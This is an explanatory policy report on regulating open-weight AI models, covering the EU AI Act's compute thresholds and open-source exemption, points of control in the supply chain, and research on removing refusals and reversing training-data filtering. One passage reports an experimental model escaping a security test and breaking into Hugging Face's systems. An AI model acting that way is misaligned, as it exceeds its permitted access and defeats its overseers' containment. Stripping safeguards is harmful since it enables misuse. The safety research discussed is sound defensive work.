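# Regulating the deployment, fine-tuning and hosting of open-weight AI models as a national policy tool

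## Open-weight models and the points a state can reach

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies in China, the United States and Europe publish such models, and firms, public agencies and individuals in many other countries build on them. The governments of those other countries mostly have no say in how the models are developed, because the developers are based abroad. This is the position of the middle powers, states such as the UK, Japan, Korea and Canada that have economic and regulatory weight but no developer at the AI frontier. The EU, as a bloc, is in much the same position. After a model is developed, these governments can regulate the terms on which it enters their market, the people who modify it, the businesses that run it or sell products built on it, and the state's own purchases. The EU has the most developed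 rules, in its AI Act.

### What a developer gives away

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer's software compares each prediction with the token that really follows and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. After trillions of tokens, the developer saves the weights to a file, which for practical purposes is the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, small enough to fit on a consumer external hard drive.

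Someone who has the file, the hardware and some free software can run the model without its developer knowing. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on additional data to change its behaviour or capabilities. Moonshot AI did this to its own model K3 on a large scale to produce the October successor, K3.1 Pro, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Anyone else may try the same on whatever budget they have. The training data usually stays with the developer. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than "open-source".

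Publishing the file also gives up most of the developer's safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Monitoring, input and output filters, and bans on abusive users operate outside the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that all of these require control over access, which the developer loses once the weights are public. Other safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, are built into the weights, and people who have the weights can often undo them.

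The developer also cannot recall the model after releasing it. It can delete the file it posted, but copies on other people's machines keep working, and their owners can pass them on. With a closed model, which users reach only through the developer's own service, the developer can fix a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off. This permanence is a large part of the appeal of open-weight models for honest users because, as AISI also says, no provider can alter or retire a model that they run themselves, and they don't have to send their data to anyone else.

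### Measuring the size of a training run

Regulators need some way to tell a large model from a small one before anyone has tested it, and the usual yardstick is training compute: the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that went into training. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice that, or four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any given token, so only those active parameters count.

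EU law presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable when its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot's earlier model, K2, is well below that threshold. *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's technical report, lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which makes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), and would cross the threshold at just over 16 trillion tokens. To stay below it, Moonshot would have had to use less than a third as many tokens per active parameter as it did for K2, whereas *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that this ratio had grown about threefold a year up to 2025. K3 is therefore very probably above the threshold, but the published model alone cannot confirm this, because anyone can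 count its parameters but only the developer can disclose the number of training tokens.

Fine-tuning takes far less compute. Training K3 on another 100 million tokens, a substantial body of specialist text, would take about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU figure.

### From the developer to the end user

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the model on 16 July, with immediate access only through the company's apps and its API, an interface through which other firms' software sends requests to a model. On 27 July Moonshot posted the weights on Hugging Face, a model hub that stores model files for others to download. By then, Willison noted, seven inference hosts, which run a model on their own computers and charge for the answers, were already selling access to K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price. Under the licence, a business that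 sells access to models, and whose group earns more than $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

Now suppose that a research group in Montreal downloads the file and fine-tunes it on French-language insurance claims. A software firm in Toronto builds the fine-tuned model into a claims-handling product. An insurer buys the product and becomes its deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. The insurer's clerks are the end users. Suppose too that Moonshot has no office or assets in Canada. The table shows what the Canadian government could do at each point, assuming it had passed suitable laws.

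| Actor | What the state can find | What it can order or fine | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer (abroad) | What the developer publishes, and the weights, which officials can test | Anything on paper; little it can collect without local assets or customers | The developer's app and API, but no existing copy of the weights |
| Model hub | Public listings; download records if the hub keeps and shares them | Removal of a listing, if the hub has local staff or business to protect | The whole site, along with every harmless model on it |
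| Inference host | Customers and, where logs exist, their use | Record-keeping, monitoring, cutting off a customer; fines on hosts with local operations | A local host directly; a foreign one by network blocks or a ban on buying from it |
| Fine-tuner | Firms and groups that sell or publish their version | Testing, documentation, fines | Sale of the altered model, but hardly its private use |
| Product builder | The product, because it is on sale | Testing, changes, recall, fines | Sale of the product |
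| Deployer | Use, through inspections and complaints | Human review, an end to the use, fines | That particular use |
| End user | Mostly the harm, afterwards | Penalties for the harmful act | Very little in advance |

Orders and fines work against those with something to lose in the country, such as the Toronto firm, the insurer or a host with a Canadian data centre. Hosts are a useful point of control because they can monitor use. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with the code-sharing company GitHub, notes that a host running models on its own platform can monitor how people use them, much as an application's developer can. A hub that only distributes files can see when a model is downloaded but not how it is used afterwards.

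Nobody has to pass through every row. Partnership on AI stresses that the chain is not linear, because some steps may never happen and one actor can fill several roles. This makes little difference to the insurer, because it wants a supported product from a supplier it can sue. But a fraudster who wants K3 without its refusals can download the file, or a version that somebody abroad has already altered, and use it directly. This skips the builder and the deployer, the rows where the state is strongest.

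A government's control over the use of a model depends partly on how people run it. In Moonshot's app, every request goes to Moonshot, which can log it, refuse it or close the account, and a government can at least block the service. An inference host has the same power over its users, and a government can reach the host if it operates within the country. With a local copy, no third party is involved. But Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI arithmetic, to run K3, so almost anyone who wants to use it will have to rent computing power from someone else. Smaller models are harder to control because more people can run them on their own hardware, though they are also less capable. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip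 scored 23 points below. Even so, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware were matching the performance of the frontier within a year or less.

### Open models in December 2026

The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. Moonshot released its weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already scored it at 55 on its index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this the first time an open-weight model, or one about to be, had placed so high. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. OpenRouter is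 only one marketplace, and its customers are probably more willing to switch models than most, so these figures may overstate how widely the newer models are used.

American companies have been releasing more open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google released its Gemma 4 models in April 2026. Amazon followed on 1 December 2026 with Ergo, now the best American open model. Europe has Mistral, in Paris, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and code. Neither leads the field, and The Next Web's summer 2026 article *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* said Europe had no industry-leading alternative.

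How far open-weight models lag behind the closed frontier depends on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a general index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. By this method, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December and Ergo was 177. K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Lags at release show no obvious trend. They were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for K3. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months using its own index.

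Tests of hacking ability give a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October that the leading open model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. An American government evaluation in April put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The difference may be partly because developers tune their models for well-known public tests. A lag of three to four months for general ability and about half a year for hacking seems a fair estimate. These are lags behind models on sale, however, and closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier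 in private.

### Why middle powers look downstream

Few countries could respond to this by building rival models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. Regulating foreign developers directly is possible but difficult. The EU has given itself that power, but The Next Web counted only 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, and the unit had struggled to get access to some of them. Open weights remove the access problem because an evaluator can download the file, but they don't help an evaluator who finds a fault get every copy corrected.

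Middle powers also want these models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that governments adopt Chinese open models because they are cheap and seem to offer control. She grants that they do offer some control, since a downloaded model can be used indefinitely. But she worries about adopters' dependence on chips, cloud services, engineers trained on one family of models and, above all, the next release, which Beijing is reportedly considering restricting. Developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have used both American and Chinese base models to avoid depending on either. A government that relies on open models has reasons to keep them available in its economy, and would rather set conditions on their use than keep them out.

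Whether such conditions make anyone safer depends on the harm. If the insurer's tool wrongly turns down claims, every party that could have prevented it is in Canada and can be identified. Partnership on AI calls this kind of harm reckless use, and ordinary product rules suit it fairly well. They are less suited to deliberate misuse. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. K3 is weaker than the best closed models at cyberattacks, but it can still do harm. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test, K3 attacked a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32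 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

An attacker can do this to a Canadian company without being in Canada or buying anything from a business there. Rules on Canadian fine-tuners, builders and deployers could therefore change which models Canadian firms sell and use while leaving that attacker as well equipped as before. The rules could also limit attackers if the largest models remain so demanding to run that attackers must rent them from hosts that some government can reach, or if a market is big enough that foreign developers change what they release everywhere to keep selling in it.

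## What can be changed after a model is released

The Montreal group that fine-tunes K3 on insurance claims and the fraudster who wants to remove its refusals start from the same file, but a law on modified models has to tell them apart. It helps to distinguish four kinds of change: specialising a model, raising its capability, weakening its safeguards, and adding tools or software around it without changing the weights. One project can involve several of them.

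### Four ways to change a model

Specialising a model means fine-tuning it for a narrower job, such as working in one language or with one company's documents. When Amazon (2026) released Ergo, it said that customers wanted open weights so that they could, among other things, customise a model with their own data.

Raising capability means making the model better at difficult tasks than it was on release. OpenAI tested how far an outsider could do this with its own gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They gave the model more reinforcement learning, in which software rewards successful answers, on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking exercises. The model improved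 substantially on many biology tests, but it still scored below o3, a leading closed model of the time, on all but one of OpenAI's own. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily with reinforcement learning, which limited the room for improvement, so a model with less of this training might gain more.

Weakening a model's safeguards makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests but leaves its knowledge roughly unchanged. Some people weaken them deliberately, and others do so by accident while specialising a model.

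Adding tools to a model requires no training. The software around a model, often called a harness, can let it search the web, open files or run code. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes researchers who think that much of the danger, and increasingly much of the safety, lies in this surrounding system. A regulator who measures modifications by training compute, in FLOP, would miss the addition of tools.

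### How easily built-in safeguards fail

People can cheaply remove the refusals of open models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* states this without qualification, and an OpenAI experiment supports it. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general ability. Most users don't have to remove the refusals themselves, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports almost no guardrails in a pilot test of such models.

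The hardware requirements of models like K3 offer some protection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that they concentrate the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. But it also points out that one altered copy can spread to many users, so only one person has to bear the cost of altering the model.

Refusals also hinder honest users. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because the American commercial models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. A rule that treated every weakening of a model's refusals as evidence of bad intent would also implicate people defending against attacks.

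Accidental weakening matters more for ordinary businesses. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety training. Screening the data doesn't help, because it contains nothing harmful. According to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), researchers have seen this in several families of models and in versions adapted for biomedicine, finance and law. One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which makes it easy to disturb. The Montreal group could therefore unknowingly publish a claims model that has lost many of K3's refusals. This might never matter inside the insurer's office, but it could on a public hub. The group can find out by repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning, and a law could reasonably require this of a firm that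 sells or publishes its version.

### Filtering the training data

A developer who keeps dangerous material out of the training data leaves much less for an attacker to recover. The best-known test of this idea on language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and Oxford University. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, removing different amounts of text about hazardous biology. Software first flagged any document with at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about one in twelve of the total. A milder one used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

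O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful for bioweapons. Always picking the longest answer got 46% of the questions right, so they removed those that models could guess from the options alone. When the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their knowledge of other subjects was intact. The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning, which quickly undid those other defences, did not restore the missing knowledge.

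Filtering has serious limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, blocked this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' training data and, for a model of fixed size, the same share of training compute. That is far below the one-third that EU guidance uses to decide when a modifier takes on a provider's duties.

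Later results are mixed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the compute. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger.

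Filtering looks less durable than it did in 2025. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models became worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at others, and again the effect was greater in larger models. But fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model tested, with 3 billion parameters. They also estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would now cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable data.

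The two studies differ mainly in how hard the filtered-out data is to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps are not many in absolute terms, and they expect good data to be the bottleneck, since the dataset and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make. Most of the relevant protein data, by contrast, is public. Filtering therefore seems to protect a model for about as long as the missing data is hard to obtain, and for this reason Maiwald and colleagues recommend controls on data or on the models themselves. Even governments of countries without AI developers can restrict access to the most hazardous datasets that their own laboratories produce.

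Developers may be able to make removed knowledge even harder to recover. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to recover the lost medical performance as with filtering alone, but at 113 million parameters, only three times as much. The fine-tuning needed for the larger model was still only about 2 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the original training.

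Partly filtering a model's training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared it with a similar model that had the full data. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills overlap as closely as they do in attacking and defending computer systems. K3 and GLM-5.3 have shown their most worrying abilities in hacking, so filtering, the most durable known safeguard, may not protect against the most immediate danger.

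Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate users want. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to produce two models from one training run, one with the sensitive knowledge and one without, so that a developer could publish only the safer version. So far this is a proof of concept on small models. A legal duty to filter would also raise a political problem, because a government that could order developers to remove virology could extend the order to other subjects. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same techniques can be used to suppress any chosen information.

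### Other defences before release

Developers can also train a model to resist later tampering, but the results have been poor. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of such methods often report that the protections survive fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but the protections fail within several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The claims are hard to compare because earlier studies used different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, was built to address this problem. A law that required models to be "tamper-resistant" would have no settled test for deciding which models comply.

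Testing a model in modified form is more useful, because it shows what the public would be getting. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the additional training it scored above human experts. A standard test would have missed that knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group concluded that even the modified model fell short of the company's "High" risk level. The company also noted that other open models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because each release makes the next one easier to justify if every developer compares its model only with what is already available.

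As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. A government institute can run them after release, when the results can still help hospitals, banks and software firms prepare but can't change the decision to publish.

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model through its own service and watches how people use it. It can then improve the safeguards or hold back the weights. Moonshot released K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, which is enough time to catch obvious faults but probably not a slow pattern of misuse. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, argue that developers of open models should also set lower warning thresholds than developers of closed ones, because they cannot rely on access controls to reduce some of the risk. Z.ai's backing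 is notable because it is a leading Chinese developer, though the framework is voluntary.

### What hosts and deployers can add

| Safeguard | Who can apply it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or suppression during training | Upstream developer | Every copy, until someone trains the knowledge back in |
| Tamper-resistance training | Upstream developer; a fine-tuner for its own version | Every copy of that version, but weakly |
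| Testing in modified form | Upstream developer before release; anyone afterwards | The decision to release, or preparations for misuse |
| Staged release | Upstream developer | Everyone, until the weights are public |
| Withdrawing a download | Developer or model hub | New downloads from that source |
| Input and output filters | Host, product builder, deployer | The copies they run |
| Logging, identity checks, account bans | Host, deployer | Their own users |
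| Limits on tools and permissions | Host, product builder, deployer | The systems they control |

Only the upstream developer can take the strongest technical measures, and only before release. The Canadian government cannot filter the training data of a model that Moonshot has already trained, but it can require the Toronto firm to put filters around its claims product. The firm could use existing filters. An updated version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that some developers publish companion models for this purpose, such as Qwen3Guard. The UK AI Security Institute says that anyone running their own copy can trivially disable such filters, but that they still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and give product builders safeguards they can use.

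Deployers also control which data and tools a model can access. If the insurer's tool can read claims but cannot send payments or run code, a mistake or a malicious document does less damage, even if the model's refusals have been removed. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open model reaches only the downstream developers who choose to adopt it. Requiring businesses to keep track of such fixes and install them would partly solve this problem.

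An inference host can protect many customers at once because its filters and logs cover everyone who uses its service. But a customer it cuts off can try another host, or rent chips and run a copy of the model without filters.

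## How the EU AI Act treats open general-purpose models

The strongest safeguards depend on what the upstream developer does before release, and the EU AI Act tries to regulate that developer wherever it is based. Anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model to the EU market has duties under the Act. If the model meets the Act's definition of open-source, its provider is exempt from three of the five basic duties, unless the model is among the most capable.

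The Act leaves several key terms vague. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets and intends to enforce them. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but a developer that departs from them should expect to defend its own reading. The Commission still applied the July 2025 version in an FAQ in April 2026.

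### General-purpose models

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into their own products. Because this is hard to check, the Commission takes it as a first indication that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model with one billion parameters would reach the compute threshold after about 17 trillion training tokens.

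The compute test can be wrong in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose. Among open models, Kimi K2 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly thirty times the threshold. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below it. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation because the smaller models on its original list came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not think the rules should cover.

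### The EU market and the provider

A developer places a model on the market by supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Uploading the weights to a public hub for download in the EU counts, as does offering the model through an API, an app or a cloud service. A model used only inside the company can also count if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to screen loan applicants would probably be covered.

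The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository is still the provider, so Moonshot AI, not Hugging Face, has the provider's duties for K3. When a consortium builds a model, the provider is usually the coordinator. People who modify a model become its provider only if the change is very large, and the Montreal group's fine-tuning is far too small to qualify.

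### Open-source licences

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer cannot charge for any of this. The developer does not have to publish the training data, so the Act's data requirements are easier to meet than those in the Open Source Initiative's definition. However, the Act's test excludes many licences that developers describe as open.

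A licence can require users to credit the developer and to share modified versions on the same terms. It can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular groups. The developer may verify users' identities for security reasons. Most other restrictions disqualify the licence. The European Commission gives these examples of terms that fail:

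- use for research or non-commercial purposes only;
- a ban on redistributing the model or its components;
- an additional licence once a product passes a certain number of monthly users;
- a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

K3 is open-weight, but its provider almost certainly cannot claim the Act's open-source exemption, whatever the model's capabilities. Its licence requires businesses above a certain size that sell access to models to sign a separate commercial agreement.

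The rule against charging also covers indirect payment. A developer loses the exemption if users must buy support or maintenance to get the model, or if they can use it only on the developer's own site and that site charges or carries advertising. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security. But a developer can give away the weights and sell optional extras, such as technical support or a premium version with more features. The usual business model of open-weight companies, a free download alongside a paid API, therefore seems compatible with the exemption.

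### What the exemption covers

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Exempt | Required |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Exempt | Required |
| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere, Article 54 | Exempt | Required |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law, Article 53(1)(c) | Required | Required |
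| Public summary of the training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Required | Required |
| Notifying the Commission, Article 52 | Does not apply | Required |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, Article 55 | Does not apply | Required |

The reasoning is that an open release already provides much of the information the first two duties are meant to produce. It does not reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright, so the duties about those remain. A firm that builds on an exempt model still gets some information, because to qualify for the exemption the developer must publish the model's capabilities, its limitations and instructions for integrating it.

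Exempting developers from appointing a representative is harder to justify on these grounds. A representative gives the authorities someone inside the EU to contact, which a published file does not. The foreign developers exempted are also the ones the EU would find hardest to reach.

None of the duties in the first five rows requires a developer to test whether its model is dangerous or to add safeguards. The Act imposes model-level safety requirements only on models, open or closed, that are classified as posing systemic risk.

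### Where the exemption ends

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model meets the first condition when its total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to The Next Web, the Commission has singled out four risks: biological attacks, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model.

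The exemption ends here because letting outsiders inspect a model's published weights can replace some documentation but does not stop the model from helping with a cyberattack. Publishing the weights also removes the developer's ability to monitor users or cut them off.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission expects some of them to notify before training starts. With the notification, a provider can try to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

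A provider cannot avoid a systemic-risk classification by pointing to its model's safeguards, since the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk. This rule is especially sensible for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one may remove its refusals.

The comparison with the most advanced models is more questionable, because the Commission does not tie the standard to a fixed level of ability, so it rises as the frontier advances. The provider of an open model that is half a year behind could argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced, even if it can do everything that made earlier closed models dangerous. This argument has some merit, since defenders may by then have better models than attackers. But many hospitals and small firms will not have adopted those better models, and the open model will stay available for years.

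The Commission also treats all versions that a developer trains from the same large initial training run as a single model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training K3 further, therefore counts as the same model as K3, and the additional training adds to K3's total. This prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by splitting its work into several releases. The rule can also delay compliance, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this applies over the model's whole lifecycle. Moonshot published K2 in July 2025, so versions it later trains from the same base would seem to get the extra time too.

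### Safety duties after the weights are public

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are the same for open and closed models and last as long as the model is in use, but an open-weight developer can carry them out only in part.

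Evaluation is the easiest to adapt, because the developer can test the model in modified form, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The guidelines give some legal support for expecting developers to do this. They make modifiers responsible for very large changes partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how those changes affect systemic risk. This seems to imply that the original provider should foresee the effects of small, common changes such as removing refusals.

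Reducing the risk is harder. After release, the developer can publish fixes but cannot make existing users install them.

Incident reporting is also weaker for open models. A closed developer can find misuse in its own logs, but an open developer depends on hosts, researchers or the press to tell it what people did with their copies. Protecting a model's weights from theft matters only until they are released, though the developer still has unreleased versions to protect.

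The safety duties affect open-weight developers mostly before they publish a model. A regulator that waits for evidence of harm will usually be too late to change the published weights.

### When a developer excludes the EU

Suppose the Toronto firm from the earlier example sells its claims product, built on K3, to an insurer in Lyon. The sale places the model on the EU market together with the product, even if the firm obtained the model in Canada. Moonshot would normally be the provider of the model. The Toronto firm would be the provider of the finished AI system, a role with its own duties.

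Paragraph 59 of the guidelines changes this if the upstream developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded both the model's distribution and use in the EU and its integration into products meant for the EU. A firm that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU then becomes the provider of the model as well.

If Moonshot put such a clause in K3's licence, the Toronto firm would take on the duties for what is very probably a systemic-risk model. It would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report incidents and summarise training data that it has never seen. It could not rely on the open-source exemption, because of the systemic risk and because a licence that bars an entire region is not open-source under the Act. Since the firm would take on these duties and probably breach the licence too, a careful firm would choose another model.

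Without this rule, a model could enter the EU inside somebody else's product and nobody would be responsible for it. The rule also makes enforcement easier by putting the duties on a company that could lose European customers. But that company cannot take the most important measures, such as filtering the training data or delaying the release. Models whose developers exclude the EU will probably appear in fewer European products, though individuals in the EU can still download and run them.

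It is less clear how much a developer must do to exclude the EU. Paragraph 59 deals with models that developers first supplied outside the EU, but uploading a model to a hub where Europeans can download it normally counts as supplying it in the EU. A developer that only forbids European use in its licence has a weaker case than one that also blocks downloads from Europe.

### A worked example: DeepSeek-V4-Pro

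DeepSeek is a useful test because it has published the number of training tokens, which Moonshot has not done for K3. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for the larger model, V4-Pro.

V4-Pro generates text, and its compute is about a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model. DeepSeek has posted the weights on Hugging Face, which places the model on the EU market unless DeepSeek has clearly excluded the EU. DeepSeek developed the model and published it under its own name, so DeepSeek is the provider. The weights and architecture are public. If the licence also meets the Commission's conditions, the model is open-source in the Act's sense, and everything then depends on systemic risk:

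6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is 3% below the threshold of 10^25, and it covers only the initial training. Training on slightly more than another trillion tokens would take the model over the threshold. DeepSeek then trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, and used them as teachers for a single final model, a technique known as distillation. Under the guidelines, DeepSeek must count the compute used to adjust the final model and to generate any training data it has not made public, but it may leave out the compute used to train the teacher models. A large part of V4-Pro's later training may therefore not count.

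The formula is also approximate. It omits the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which might be enough to close a 3% gap. The European Commission lets providers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, so an honest estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 could correspond to a true figure anywhere between about 6.8 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25.

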